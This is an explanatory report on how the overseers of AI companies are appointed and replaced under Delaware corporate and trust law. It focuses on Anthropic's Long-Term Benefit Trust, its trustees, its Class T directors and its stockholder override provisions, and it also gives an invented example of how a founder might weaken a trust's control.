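# Who appoints, and who can replace, the overseers of AI companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta

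## How overseers are appointed and their rules changed under company and trust law

Corporate governance is the set of rules that determine who runs a company and who can replace them. In an ordinary American corporation, stockholders elect a board of directors, and the board hires and fires the chief executive. Three companies that develop AI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, have each set up an additional body to check management on behalf of people who may own no stock. The members of these bodies, whether called trustees, directors or board members, are the overseers. They can do little to check management if management can replace them at will or take away their powers. Whether management can do this depends on each body's governing documents and the law that applies to them, which is mostly Delaware law.

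The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a majority of the company's directors through a special class of stock, Class T. In 2023, Anthropic presented the Trust as an experiment in making directors weigh the public's interest alongside stockholders' returns.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI Group PBC, the business behind ChatGPT, and uses its Class N stock to appoint that company's directors. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to take safety measures, up to halting the release of a model.

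Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions to take down posts on its social networks or leave them up. Meta pays for the board through the Oversight Board Trust, which the company created in 2019.

Meta's Oversight Board rules on content decisions, not on the safety of the company's AI models. It belongs in this comparison with the overseers of Anthropic and OpenAI because its appointment and amendment rules are fully public.

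### Stockholders, directors and classes of stock

Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a board manages the corporation or directs the people who do. The bylaws or the board determine how officers are chosen. In practice, the board picks the chief executive, who hires everyone else. Stockholders exercise control by electing directors. By default, under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter, they vote at an annual meeting with one vote per share, and the candidates with the most votes win, even without a majority.

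Holders of a majority of the shares can dismiss a director without giving a reason, unless the directors serve staggered terms, in which case the stockholders normally need a cause such as misconduct. Unless the charter forbids it, stockholders with enough votes can act without a meeting or prior notice by signing a written consent. By default, one person with most of the votes can therefore remove the entire board within a day.

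Shares need not carry equal votes, though. Under the Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter, a company can issue classes of stock with full, limited or no voting power, and a share can carry many votes or a fraction of one. Anthropic's single Class F share carries 50.1% of the voting power, according to Wise's *Anthropic IPO Live* (2026). A charter can also give one class the right to elect its own directors. Only that class can remove those directors without cause, however many votes the other stockholders have. The other stockholders can still remove them for cause, and a court can remove a director in a few extreme cases, such as a felony connected with the director's duties. Anthropic's Class T and OpenAI's Class N stock both rely on a class's right to elect its own directors.

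### Which document outranks which, and how they change

A corporation's founding document is its certificate of incorporation, or charter, which the company files with the state. It sets the classes of stock and their votes. The bylaws cover more routine matters, such as meetings, notices and often the number of directors. Under the Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter, a bylaw may not contradict the charter. Stockholders can amend the bylaws by vote, without the board. The charter can also let directors amend the bylaws, but stockholders keep their power to do so.

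A trust agreement falls outside this ranking. It binds the trustees, who may own stock in the company. The charter sets the rights attached to that stock, while the trust agreement sets who may serve as trustee and how trustees must use those rights. Both documents therefore affect how secure the trustees are.

A corporation's charter is harder to change than its bylaws. Section 242, in the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* subchapter, sets the default procedure. The board must first adopt a resolution that states the amendment and declares it advisable; stockholders cannot start the process. The amendment then needs the votes of a majority of all outstanding stock entitled to vote, so an unvoted share has the same effect as a vote against. A few minor changes, such as a new company name, do not need a stockholder vote.

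An amendment also needs the separate approval of a class of shares if it would change the par value or authorized number of those shares, or alter their "powers, preferences, or special rights" for the worse. This applies even if the shares otherwise carry no vote. If a class consists of a single share, its holder can therefore block such an amendment.

Courts read section 242's class-vote requirement narrowly. In 2022 Fox Corporation and Snap each amended their charters to shield officers from certain damages claims. Holders of Class A stock sued, arguing that section 242 unambiguously gave their class a vote, according to the opinion published by the Delaware Courts. They lost in the Delaware Supreme Court, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Issues Decision Emphasizing Stability of Corporate Law* (2024). The court confined the class vote to rights that belong to a class as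 such, whereas every stockholder has an interest in suing a careless officer. An amendment can therefore leave a class worse off in practice without giving it a vote.

A charter can require a larger majority than the statute does. Repealing that requirement takes the same larger majority, so a bare majority cannot remove it and then act alone.

### Public benefit corporations, nonprofits and purpose trusts

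Anthropic and OpenAI Group are public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies with a public purpose written into their charters. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, their directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated public benefit. To meet this duty, a director need only make an informed, disinterested decision that at least one person of sound judgment would approve. The purpose clause does not create a duty that members of the public could enforce against a director.

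Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and they must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. In a listed company valued at $500 billion, 2% would be $10 billion of stock, so the threshold would be $2 million, or 0.0004% of the company. Many investors in a listed AI company could therefore sue, but a person with no stock could not, whatever harm the company's models had done. The purpose is a charter clause, which the board and the stockholders can amend under section 242. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that PBC status lets directors consider the public but does not make them answerable to it, and gave this as a reason for adding the Trust.

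In a nonprofit corporation, members take the place of the stockholders who would elect or dismiss a company's board. If the nonprofit's documents do not identify any members, the members are the people entitled to vote for the board. Many nonprofits give that vote to the sitting directors, who thus choose their own successors, an arrangement called a self-perpetuating board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, gives hospital boards as the familiar example. The three lawyers helped to design Anthropic's trust, whose trustees also choose their successors. A nonprofit's board can usually rewrite its charter too, since section 242 requires only a majority of all the directors unless the charter gives members a vote.

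The state attorney general is the remaining outside check on such a board, protecting charitable assets on the public's behalf and able to sue directors who divert them from the charity's purpose. This role barely appears in Delaware's corporate statute, which requires anyone who asks the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, to put a custodian in charge of a charity to send the attorney general a copy of the request within a week. An attorney general does not ordinarily choose a charity's directors, so a board that stays within the charity's purpose can keep choosing its own members indefinitely.

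In an ordinary trust, a settlor, the party that creates the trust, hands property to trustees who manage it for named beneficiaries, and the beneficiaries can sue if the trustees misbehave. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries. Its trustees hold the property, which may be one share of stock, to advance a stated purpose, and someone else must hold them to that purpose. Delaware's purpose trust statute, in the current text published by Counsel Stack, calls that person an enforcer. The trust agreement can name the enforcer and can give one person the exclusive right to sue. If no enforcer is willing and able to serve, the Court of Chancery appoints one. Unless the agreement rules this out, a person whose interest in the purpose goes beyond that of the general public may ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer, but under this wording a citizen who is merely worried about AI cannot.

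Much of the wording dates from August 2025, when Delaware's governor signed the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 12 and Title 13*, which applies to both old and new trusts. Settlors mostly have whatever continuing powers they reserved in the agreement. Plural Policy's summary of the act, *HB 103* (2025), notes that Delaware also has a separate procedure for modifying a trust by consent while its settlor is living, though "living" fits poorly when the settlor is a company. Under this procedure, any enforcers of a purpose trust must agree, or state in writing that they do not object, unless the agreement provides otherwise.

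### An invented example: one share that elects three of five directors

Suppose a company called Lantern has 1,000 ordinary shares with one vote each, and one special share, owned by a purpose trust, with no vote on general matters. The charter lets the holder of the special share elect three directors and the ordinary shareholders, voting as a class, elect the rest. The bylaws set a five-member board. Lantern's founder owns 600 ordinary shares and wants to end the trust's control of the board.

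The founder's most obvious option is to amend the charter to delete the special share's right. The founder has the stockholder majority but needs a board resolution first, and the trust's three directors can refuse it. If two of their seats are vacant, however, the three remaining directors still form a quorum of the five-seat board, and the founder's two directors can pass the resolution over the trust's one. The trust can still block the amendment in a class vote, because the amendment removes a right that belongs only to the special class, and the trust owns the whole class. Section 242 provides this veto even if the charter does not mention it, but a cautious drafter still adds a clause requiring the trust's consent to any change in the special share's rights.

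A subtler method is to enlarge the board. The founder uses 600 votes to amend the bylaws and raise the number of directors from five to nine, which requires no board resolution. Under the default rule for vacancies, section 223 in the text published by Counsel Stack, the two directors elected by the ordinary shares can fill the four new seats at once. The trust then has three of the nine directors, and it gets no class vote because the charter has not been amended. Fixing the number of directors at five in the charter would help, since the founder would then need a charter amendment, which requires a board resolution. But the special share would still elect three directors after that amendment, so a court following the Fox and Snap decision might well find that no right of the class had changed. A better clause would give the special share the right to elect a majority of the directors, whatever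 their number. It should also refer to a majority of the directors' votes, because a Delaware charter can give one director more votes than another.

The founder can use new stock to weaken the trust's control over director elections in two ways. If the charter authorizes 100 special shares and Lantern has issued only one, the board can sell the other 99 to a friend of the founder, who can then outvote the trust within that class and replace all three directors. Or, if the charter lets the board create new series of stock by resolution, the board can create one that elects several directors of its own. Both routes need a board majority, which the founder has if enough of the trust's seats are empty or its directors yield to the founder. To prevent this, the charter can authorize exactly one special share and require the trust's consent to any new stock with a right to elect directors. Raising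 the authorized total normally takes a class vote, but a charter may let the voting stock as a whole decide instead, and such a clause has to exclude the special share to preserve the trust's protection.

A merger avoids the amendment procedure. The founder sets up a shell company, Lantern merges into it, and under the merger agreement the trust receives a small payment for its share, which ceases to exist. Section 251 of the Delaware Code governs mergers and by default requires approval by the board and a majority of the outstanding voting stock. The class vote in section 242 applies to charter amendments, not mergers. Section 102 allows a charter to require the vote of a particular class for any corporate action, so the drafter can add a clause forbidding a merger, a conversion into another kind of entity or a sale of the whole business without the trust's consent.

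Together these clauses make the share hard to attack, so the founder looks instead to the trustees who control it. If the trust agreement lets the founder, the company or some majority of stockholders dismiss the trustees and name others, the replacements inherit all the charter's protections and can consent to whatever the old trustees would have refused.

### Four questions for each body

The same four questions apply to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the OpenAI Foundation and the Oversight Board:

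1. Who names the overseers, both at the start and when a seat falls vacant?
2. Who can remove them, and does that person need a reason?
3. Who can rewrite the rules, and do the overseers have to agree?
4. Who can enforce the rules, in court or otherwise, when somebody breaks them?

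## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust: how trustees and directors are chosen

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has seats for five trustees, who have no stake in Anthropic. They choose their own successors and most of the company's directors. If the trustees thought that Dario Amodei, the current chief executive, was handling a dangerous model badly, they could not dismiss him themselves. They would have to persuade the directors they had elected to do it, or elect others who would.

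The plan for such a body dates from 2021, when Anthropic's Series A funding documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic looked for weaknesses in the legal design and searched for members. When its Series C round closed in 2023, it amended its charter to create the Class T stock and gave all of it to the Trust.

The Trust's Class T stock has no economic rights and no vote on general stockholder matters, only the power to elect and remove the Class T directors. Those directors make up a majority of the board's authorized members, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary filing for its stock market listing. The Trust held 1,000 Class T shares until a charter amendment in September 2026 consolidated them into one, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) by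 loops, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong. This didn't change control, since the Trust owned the whole class before and after.

### Selection, terms and pay of trustees

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year of searching and interviewing. The Trust also has an administrative trustee, a Delaware trust institution whose narrow role is to keep the Trust under Delaware's law and courts.

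Before appointing anyone, the trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views, according to Morley and colleagues. The company can therefore argue against any candidate, but the trustees can still appoint that person. Executives also meet at least some candidates. When Anthropic announced that Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, was joining the Trust, he mentioned conversations with Dario Amodei and the company's president, Daniela Amodei.

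Trustees serve one-year terms. Morley and colleagues present the short term as a form of accountability, since the other trustees must decide each year whether to keep each member. But they can also drop a trustee at the end of any year without alleging misconduct, which could make a lone dissenter easy to remove. Members of the Federal Reserve's board, by contrast, have fourteen-year terms so that nobody can quickly punish them for an unpopular decision.

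Anthropic does not explain in its public descriptions of the Trust whether anyone can remove a trustee before their term ends. The trust agreement presumably covers this, but Anthropic had not published it by October 7, 2026, when loops urged the company to publish it and noted that it might contain further rules on choosing trustees. Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that large enough majorities of stockholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

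Trustees own no equity in Anthropic and do not share in its profits. When the economist Ben Bernanke joined the trust in July 2026, Anthropic wrote that trustees are paid only for their time and service, but it did not give an amount. The amount matters because even a trustee with no shares may hesitate to risk a large fee that comes up for renewal every year.

### Trustees since 2023

Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health organization, has chaired the Trust from the start. The other initial trustees were:

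- Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute
- Kanika Bahl, head of the development charity Evidence Action
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems act as people intend
- Zach Robinson, then interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US

Matheny left in December 2023, and Christiano left in April 2024, when he joined the US government's AI Safety Institute. The remaining three trustees added nobody until June 2025, when they appointed Fontaine, head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.

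In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, was joining the trust and that Bahl and Robinson had finished their terms, which left three trustees again. Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, became the fourth in July. Cuéllar left in August to become an Anthropic executive, and in October the trustees appointed Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist.

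As of October 21, 2026, the trustees were Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke and Stubbs, with one seat vacant (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19.

From December 2023 up to that October list, the Trust had fewer than five trustees, and by then Shah was the only original trustee left. For roughly 22 of the 30 months from April 2024 to October 2026, it had only three. If the trustees decide by majority, two people could have chosen directors for one of the world's most valuable companies during those months.

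### From one director to a majority

The Trust's Class T stock let it elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, and finally three. Each increase depended on time passing or on the company raising a certain amount of money. Anthropic announced in 2023 that the Trust would be able to elect a majority of the board within four years, by 2027, but did not give the funding amounts or the intermediate dates.

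Anthropic gave two reasons for the delay. It wanted a chance to correct an untested structure, and it believed that a young company works best when it answers to few people. It argued that as a company grows, its decisions affect more outsiders and the need for checks increases. The Series C documents also created a board seat for those who invested in that round or later, so that they would still be represented as the Trust's share of the board grew.

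The seats filled slowly at first, then quickly. By 2026 the board had grown from five seats to seven, so a majority required four directors instead of three.

| Date | Change | Trust-appointed directors among those sitting |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jay Kreps joins | 1 of 4 |
| May 2025 | Reed Hastings joins | 2 of 5 |
| February 2026 | Chris Liddell joins | 3 of 6 |
| Between February and May 2026 | Vas Narasimhan joins | 4 of 7 |
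| May 2026 | Kreps resigns | 3 of 6 |

Kreps was the chief executive of Confluent, a data infrastructure company, and Anthropic credited the Trust with the appointment. Hastings co-founded Netflix, Liddell had been chief financial officer of Microsoft, and Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis. When Anthropic announced Liddell's appointment, it described the board as elected by stockholders and the Trust but did not say which of them had chosen him. When Narasimhan joined next, Anthropic announced that Trust-appointed directors now made up a majority. That majority, four of seven, requires counting Liddell as one of the Trust's directors, because the other three were Dario and Daniela Amodei, whom the common stockholders had elected, and Yasmin Razavi, whom the investors had chosen.

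The majority therefore arrived about three years after the Trust received its stock, within the four-year limit. Meeting that limit is only weak evidence that the trustees used their power promptly, because fundraising could bring the date forward. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed for its listing. Milestones drawn up in 2023, when the whole Series C round came to $450 million, were probably far smaller, so the Trust may well have had the right to a majority for some time before it elected one. Critics were already asking in May 2024 whether the first appointment had happened on schedule.

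Anthropic's case for a gradual phase-in explains why the Trust should gain its rights slowly, but not why trustees would leave a seat empty once they could fill it. A better answer to this criticism is that good directors are hard to find. Anthropic's search for the first trustees took a year, and a hurried appointment could do more harm than a vacancy.

### What one empty seat did to the majority

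The majority lasted a few months at most. Kreps resigned in May 2026, and loops presumes the reason was a conflict of interest. The Trust had still not replaced Kreps by October 7. Between those dates, the board had six members, three chosen by the Trust and three by the stockholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter.

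For more than four months, the Trust had a majority of the board's seats but not a majority of the votes, because one of its seats was empty. If the board had voted that summer on whether to delay a new model, the Trust's three directors might have voted for the delay and the other three against it. Dario Amodei, one of the three opponents, would then have broken the tie, and the model would have gone ahead. A fourth Trust-appointed director who agreed with the other three would have made the vote four to three for the delay. Directors do not have to vote with the people who appointed them, and there is no public sign that the board split this way.

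The Form S-1 allows for the same gap after the listing, because it provides for the Trust to have a majority of the *authorized* members, meaning seats, filled or not. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German-language version of a Wall Street Journal article, put the Trust's share at four of seven directors on October 22. That figure matches the number of seats, whether or not the Trust had filled the fourth.

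Management did not take this majority away, and the trustees could restore it whenever they agreed on a candidate. The Trust is the only holder of Class T stock, so it doesn't need other stockholders' support. loops thought the trustees should hurry. The Trust was itself short of members at the time, with only three trustees between Cuéllar's departure in August and Stubbs's arrival in October.

It is also unclear how freely the trustees can choose directors. Anthropic's charter refers to a separate "Voting Agreement", to which the Trust appears to be a party. Anthropic had not published the agreement as of early October, and loops suggested that it might commit the Trust to appointing directors in certain ways. Investors in private companies commonly use such agreements to promise to vote for one another's nominees. If the Trust made a similar promise, its right to elect four directors would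 give it less power than it appears to.

The trustees' choices matter more in a listed Anthropic because the founders' Class F share has just over half of the votes for the remaining seats. That also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which excuse such companies from having a majority of independent directors. Anthropic can therefore have a majority of directors independent of its founders only if the trustees choose them.

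### How independent the trustees are

The ban on owning equity removes the trustees' most obvious conflict of interest, because they gain nothing when Anthropic's share price rises. A director who owned shares would have gained enormously as the company's valuation climbed to $965 billion in May 2026, and might hesitate to vote to hold back a profitable model. Most of the trustees also had prominent careers before they joined, so they don't depend on Anthropic for their income or reputation.

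Cuéllar's case shows a weakness in this protection. When he joined in January 2026, he planned to return to Stanford University that summer to run a research center and a scholarship program. Instead, he became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer in August. In that post he reports to Daniela Amodei, according to *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* (Dastin, 2026). Amodei is the company's president and chairs its board.

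Cuéllar was one of only three trustees from January to July, when Liddell and Narasimhan joined the board and completed the Trust's majority. He was in a position to help choose both directors, and within months he was working for the company's president. Nothing public suggests that he was discussing a job at the time or that the prospect of one affected any decision. But the rules against holding equity did not stop him from moving straight from the Trust into a senior job at the company. A trustee who hopes for such a job has a reason to stay on good terms with management, and outsiders cannot tell which trustees have that hope. A waiting period of a year or two between leaving the Trust and joining the company would largely remove the problem.

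Stubbs's ties to the company are looser. Until shortly before his appointment, he advised Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences on generative AI and helped its members get access to several leading models, including Anthropic's Claude, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). He still sits on the faculty's generative AI committee. This is a minor concern, because buying a product does not create a personal stake in the seller. Stubbs also declined to answer the newspaper's questions and referred all inquiries to Anthropic, which is more awkward because an overseer who leaves public communication to the company will find it harder to criticize it in public.

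Besides serving as a trustee, Bernanke is to contribute to Anthropic's economic research and other areas of its work. Trustees who work with the staff will understand the company better and may hear of problems that a formal report would leave out. But they may also come to see themselves as the company's advisers and find it harder to judge projects they took part in.

Morley and colleagues, who drafted the Trust's legal arrangements as Anthropic's outside counsel, wrote that they wanted the trustees to have a degree of independence but also a close working relationship with the company. Under the trust agreement, both Anthropic and groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough can enforce the Trust's terms, so the company can take its own overseers to court for straying from the Trust's purpose. Morley and colleagues did not mention any comparable right for members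 of the public, on whose behalf the Trust is supposed to act.

This evidence suggests that the trustees are well insulated from Anthropic's share price but much less insulated from its management. Executives hear about candidates in advance, work alongside trustees and have hired one of them. These ties don't let management dictate an appointment, but they make it unlikely that the trustees will often pick someone the company's leaders strongly oppose.

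### The move away from AI safety specialists

Christiano was the only one of the five initial trustees who worked mainly on technical AI safety research. Since he left in 2024, the Trust has added a national security expert, a judge, an economist and an astrophysicist. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, concluded after reading the Form S-1 that the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. He expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough of the founders have left, which makes its membership more important.

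The Trust has elected directors from data infrastructure, entertainment, finance and medicine. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, left the board around the time Kreps joined.

Anthropic presents the Trust's breadth as deliberate. When announcing both Fontaine and Cuéllar, it said the Trust's membership reflected the effects advanced AI would have on global health, international security and society as a whole. Shah said Cuéllar's background in law and international affairs was valuable as AI became a factor in competition between nations. Shah also said, when discussing Bernanke, that the institutions around AI would matter as much as the technology.

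These are good reasons for adding other kinds of expertise, but they do not explain why the trustees never replaced the AI safety expertise they lost. The Form S-1 still lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields, ahead of national security, public policy and social enterprise. None of the four trustees in office in October 2026 is clearly an AI safety expert, although Stubbs has written about whether scientists can reproduce research done with AI.

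How much trustees' technical background matters depends on what they are expected to do. If their job is mainly to choose sound directors and stand up to pressure, a former central banker may be better suited to it than a machine learning researcher. Such trustees might look for a director like Narasimhan, who has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines in an industry where companies must prove that a product is safe before selling it. But trustees also have to recognize when a director is failing. If Anthropic's staff assured the board that a new model was safe and the board accepted a weak argument, a trustee with a technical background would be more likely to notice.

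### What trustees can find out, and what they can do about it

Under an agreement with Anthropic, trustees can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose, according to Morley and colleagues. The company may refuse for certain reasons, such as to protect confidential customer information or to avoid an effort clearly out of proportion to the benefit. Trustees would seem well within their rights to request the results of a dangerous-capability test, but might not be entitled to records of how particular customers had misused a model. "Resources" could presumably include outside experts, who would partly make up for the lack of a safety researcher among the trustees.

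A right to request information is most useful to people who already know what to ask for, so the charter requires the company to notify the Trust before some major decisions. loops gives two examples from the charter as it stood before the listing: the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model and of a majority of the company's shares. Anthropic's 2023 description limits the notice requirement to actions that could significantly alter the corporation or its business. Releasing an ordinary new model would not obviously qualify, even if the model had worrying abilities.

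The trustees also give the board and management nonbinding advice on important decisions, especially those involving AI's risks and effects on society. According to Bilanz, the Trust can stop company decisions, but in the 2023 design it could do so only indirectly, through the directors it elects. Anthropic did not expect the Trust to intervene in everyday business. The company's example of a proper concern for the Trust was whether its leaders had good reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks and protect them from theft by foreign governments, instead of racing to be first to market.

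If the trustees learned of a planned release they considered reckless, they could ask for the test results and urge the board to wait. If the directors the Trust had elected disagreed, the trustees could remove them and elect others, who could then vote to stop the release or replace the chief executive. But finding suitable directors can take months, as the long vacancy after Kreps's resignation suggests, while a release can go ahead in days. The Trust is therefore better suited to changing how Anthropic makes such decisions over several years than to stopping a particular release.

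## Who can overrule or rewrite Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it disclosed that sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. It called these provisions a "failsafe" and explained that it included them because the Trust was experimental. The trustees choose their own successors, so if nobody else could intervene, the company might be stuck with bad trustees indefinitely.

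The required majorities were to rise as the Trust gained the right to elect more directors. Anthropic expected that by then it would have more experience with the Trust and less need to revise it, and that its own decisions would have larger consequences. It did not publish the percentages or explain whose votes would count toward them.

### The "powerless trust" debate

In May 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the website AI Lab Watch, argued there in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that these omissions made the Trust impossible to judge from outside. Anthropic mostly cited the Trust as evidence that it would put safety ahead of profit. But stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish it, he wrote, and Anthropic had not shown publicly that the trustees could do anything the stockholders disliked. The missing percentages were central to his complaint.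 If 55% of the votes were enough to dissolve the Trust, it would be little more than an advisory committee, but if dissolving it took 95%, the trustees could oppose most stockholders without losing their power.

Stein-Perlman later obtained Anthropic's certificate of incorporation. In AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, he quoted a clause that offered two alternative routes. One of them, the founders' route, required all of the following:

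- at least 75% of the voting common stock held by the founders
- at least 50% of the Series A preferred stock, which Anthropic sold in an early funding round
- at least 75% of the voting power of the other preferred stock that could vote

The alternative was a vote of at least 85% of all stock entitled to vote generally, regardless of who held it. Non-voting preferred stock did not count under either route, and the 85% calculation also excluded any votes attached to the Trust's Class T stock.

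These final figures were stricter than the earlier ones. Until November 2025, the founders' route required only majorities of the founders' stock and the preferred stock, and the all-stockholder route required 75% of all votes instead of 85%. The change made the all-stockholder route harder to use, because just over 15% of the votes could block it, down from just over 25%.

The founders' route gave them a strong veto. If seven founders had held equal amounts of voting stock, any two could have blocked its use, because the other five would have had only 71%. But investors holding preferred stock also had to approve. On the 85% route, nobody had a guaranteed veto. The founders could have been outvoted if they held less than 15% of the votes and everyone else agreed.

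Stein-Perlman was not sure that this clause was the failsafe, and suggested that Anthropic might have been describing the trust agreement instead. If the clause was the failsafe, he thought Anthropic's description of it was "odd and misleading". He also read another clause to mean that the Class T stock would last forever unless the Trust chose to convert it, although he said this reading "seems crazy". If this reading was right, stockholders could not use the certificate to take away the Trust's votes without its consent, however large their majority.

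Some who replied to him thought a check on the trustees was reasonable but worried about who would hold it. Amazon and Google had invested heavily in Anthropic, and a few large investors acting together might reach a threshold that sounded high. One person described how an activist investor could profit from the failsafe by buying enough shares to reach the supermajority, replacing Anthropic's managers with people who cared only about profit, and selling after the share price rose.

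The same reply suggested weighting each stockholder's votes by the square root of their shares, so that overruling the trustees would require many separate people to agree. Suppose one investor owns a million shares and 100 employees own 10,000 each. The two sides would be equal under ordinary voting, but the square-root rule would give the investor 1,000 votes and the employees 100 each, or 10,000 together. However, the investor could also get 10,000 votes by dividing the million shares among 100 friendly companies, so the rule would work only if Anthropic could tell who really owned its stock.

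Other replies questioned whether stockholders could start the process, since a charter amendment needs a board resolution and a board on which the Trust's directors have a majority could refuse to pass one. One commenter suspected that the right of Anthropic and long-standing stockholders to enforce the trust agreement was a separate way to disempower the trustees. Such a right normally lets its holders make the trustees follow the existing terms, but not change those terms. Still, a company that can sue its overseers has some leverage over them even if it never wins a case.

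The debate resumed as Anthropic prepared to go public. In June, Fortune (2026) called the investors' power a "kill switch" when describing a paper that nevertheless judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's. The certificate's thresholds required either near-unanimity or the founders' cooperation, whereas "kill switch" suggests something one person could flip. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, returned to Stein-Perlman's original discussion and answered "Kinda" to the question of whether the Trust really elected a majority of the board, as Anthropic had promised.

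### The certificate before the listing

Anthropic amended its certificate again in September 2026. The new version, which loops read in early October, had no provision letting other stockholders override the Trust. Class T stock could turn into ordinary common stock, ending its power to elect directors, but only with the Trust's consent and a supermajority of several other classes.

This reading supports the interpretation that Stein-Perlman had found hard to believe. If the thresholds he published belonged to this conversion clause, they were an extra condition on a step the Trust had already agreed to take, not a way to force it. The clause would then also have protected the Trust's role from the trustees themselves. Future trustees who wanted to please management could not have given up their power to elect directors without the approval of most of the other stockholders.

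loops concluded that any override had to be in the trust agreement, which presumably let some large majority of stockholders dissolve the Trust. Anthropic had to file its certificate with Delaware, but it did not have to file the trust agreement anywhere. As late as October 22, four days before Anthropic published its Form S-1, Bilanz described the Trust's terms as undisclosed.

The override's practical effect depends on which document contains it. A clause in the certificate would apply to the stock, for example by cancelling its right to elect directors. A clause in the trust agreement could instead let someone dismiss the trustees or dissolve the Trust. After a dismissal, the Class T stock would keep all its rights, and the new trustees could use them to replace four directors. A stockholder who wanted control of the company could gain more from this than from cancelling the stock.

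The pre-listing documents also limited what the Trust's directors could do once elected. According to loops, earlier versions of the certificate required certain matters, listed in a secret agreement, to be approved by either 61% of the directors or the one director chosen by the preferred stockholders. On a seven-member board, 61% means five votes, so the Trust's four directors could not have approved those matters alone. By October 2026 the certificate no longer contained that rule, but loops thought a separate, unpublished agreement with investors probably still gave the investors' director some powers.

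### Five classes of stock

loops expected Anthropic to amend the certificate once more just before the listing, to give the founders extra votes. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* had already reported the plan, which was to help insulate Dario Amodei and the other co-founders from outside stockholders. It was the first time that Anthropic's leaders would have more votes than their ordinary shares gave them.

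Anthropic had five classes of common stock when its shares began trading on November 19. The table is based on Anthropic's Form S-1 and Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders | One per share on general matters, 49.9% in total | Yes |
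| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners; Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes the Class T directors | No |

Class N stock largely removes the old worry about Amazon and Google. After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google owned 13.4%, according to the final prospectus as described in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). All of it was Class N, which has no vote on general matters. The seven companies that bought another $26 billion of stock in a private sale alongside the offering, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, also received only Class N.

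A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its whole stake to pension funds, the funds could vote, but the founders' share of the vote would not shrink. The Class A shares divide a fixed 49.9% of the vote among themselves, so each of the other Class A shares would count for less.

### What the founders' share decides

Founder LLC has seven members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Wise noted that Ben Mann, often called a co-founder, isn't a member. A majority of the members decides how the LLC votes its Class F share, so any four can control 50.1% of the general vote.

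That vote elects three of Anthropic's seven directors and decides stockholder proposals. Because 50.1% is a majority, the Class A holders cannot defeat a united Founder LLC even if they all vote against it. Anthropic warned buyers in its Form S-1 that Class A holders generally cannot affect an outcome "regardless of how they vote".

The founders also get votes from their ordinary shares. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg, or nearly 1.7 billion in all. The Public Benefit Fund's 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. The founders' stake is therefore about 10%. At least a third of all shares are non-voting Class N, so the founders own around 15% of Class A, which gives them about another 7% of the general vote. If they all voted the same way, they would have about 57%.

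The Class F share has no vote on the Class T directors, who are the other four members of the board. The Trust elects them, and the founders cannot dismiss them by outvoting it. However, Zinner mentions that one of those four seats requires additional approval. The Trust has a majority of only one seat, so if the founders or the directors they elect could withhold that approval, they could limit the Trust to three directors for as long as the disagreement lasted.

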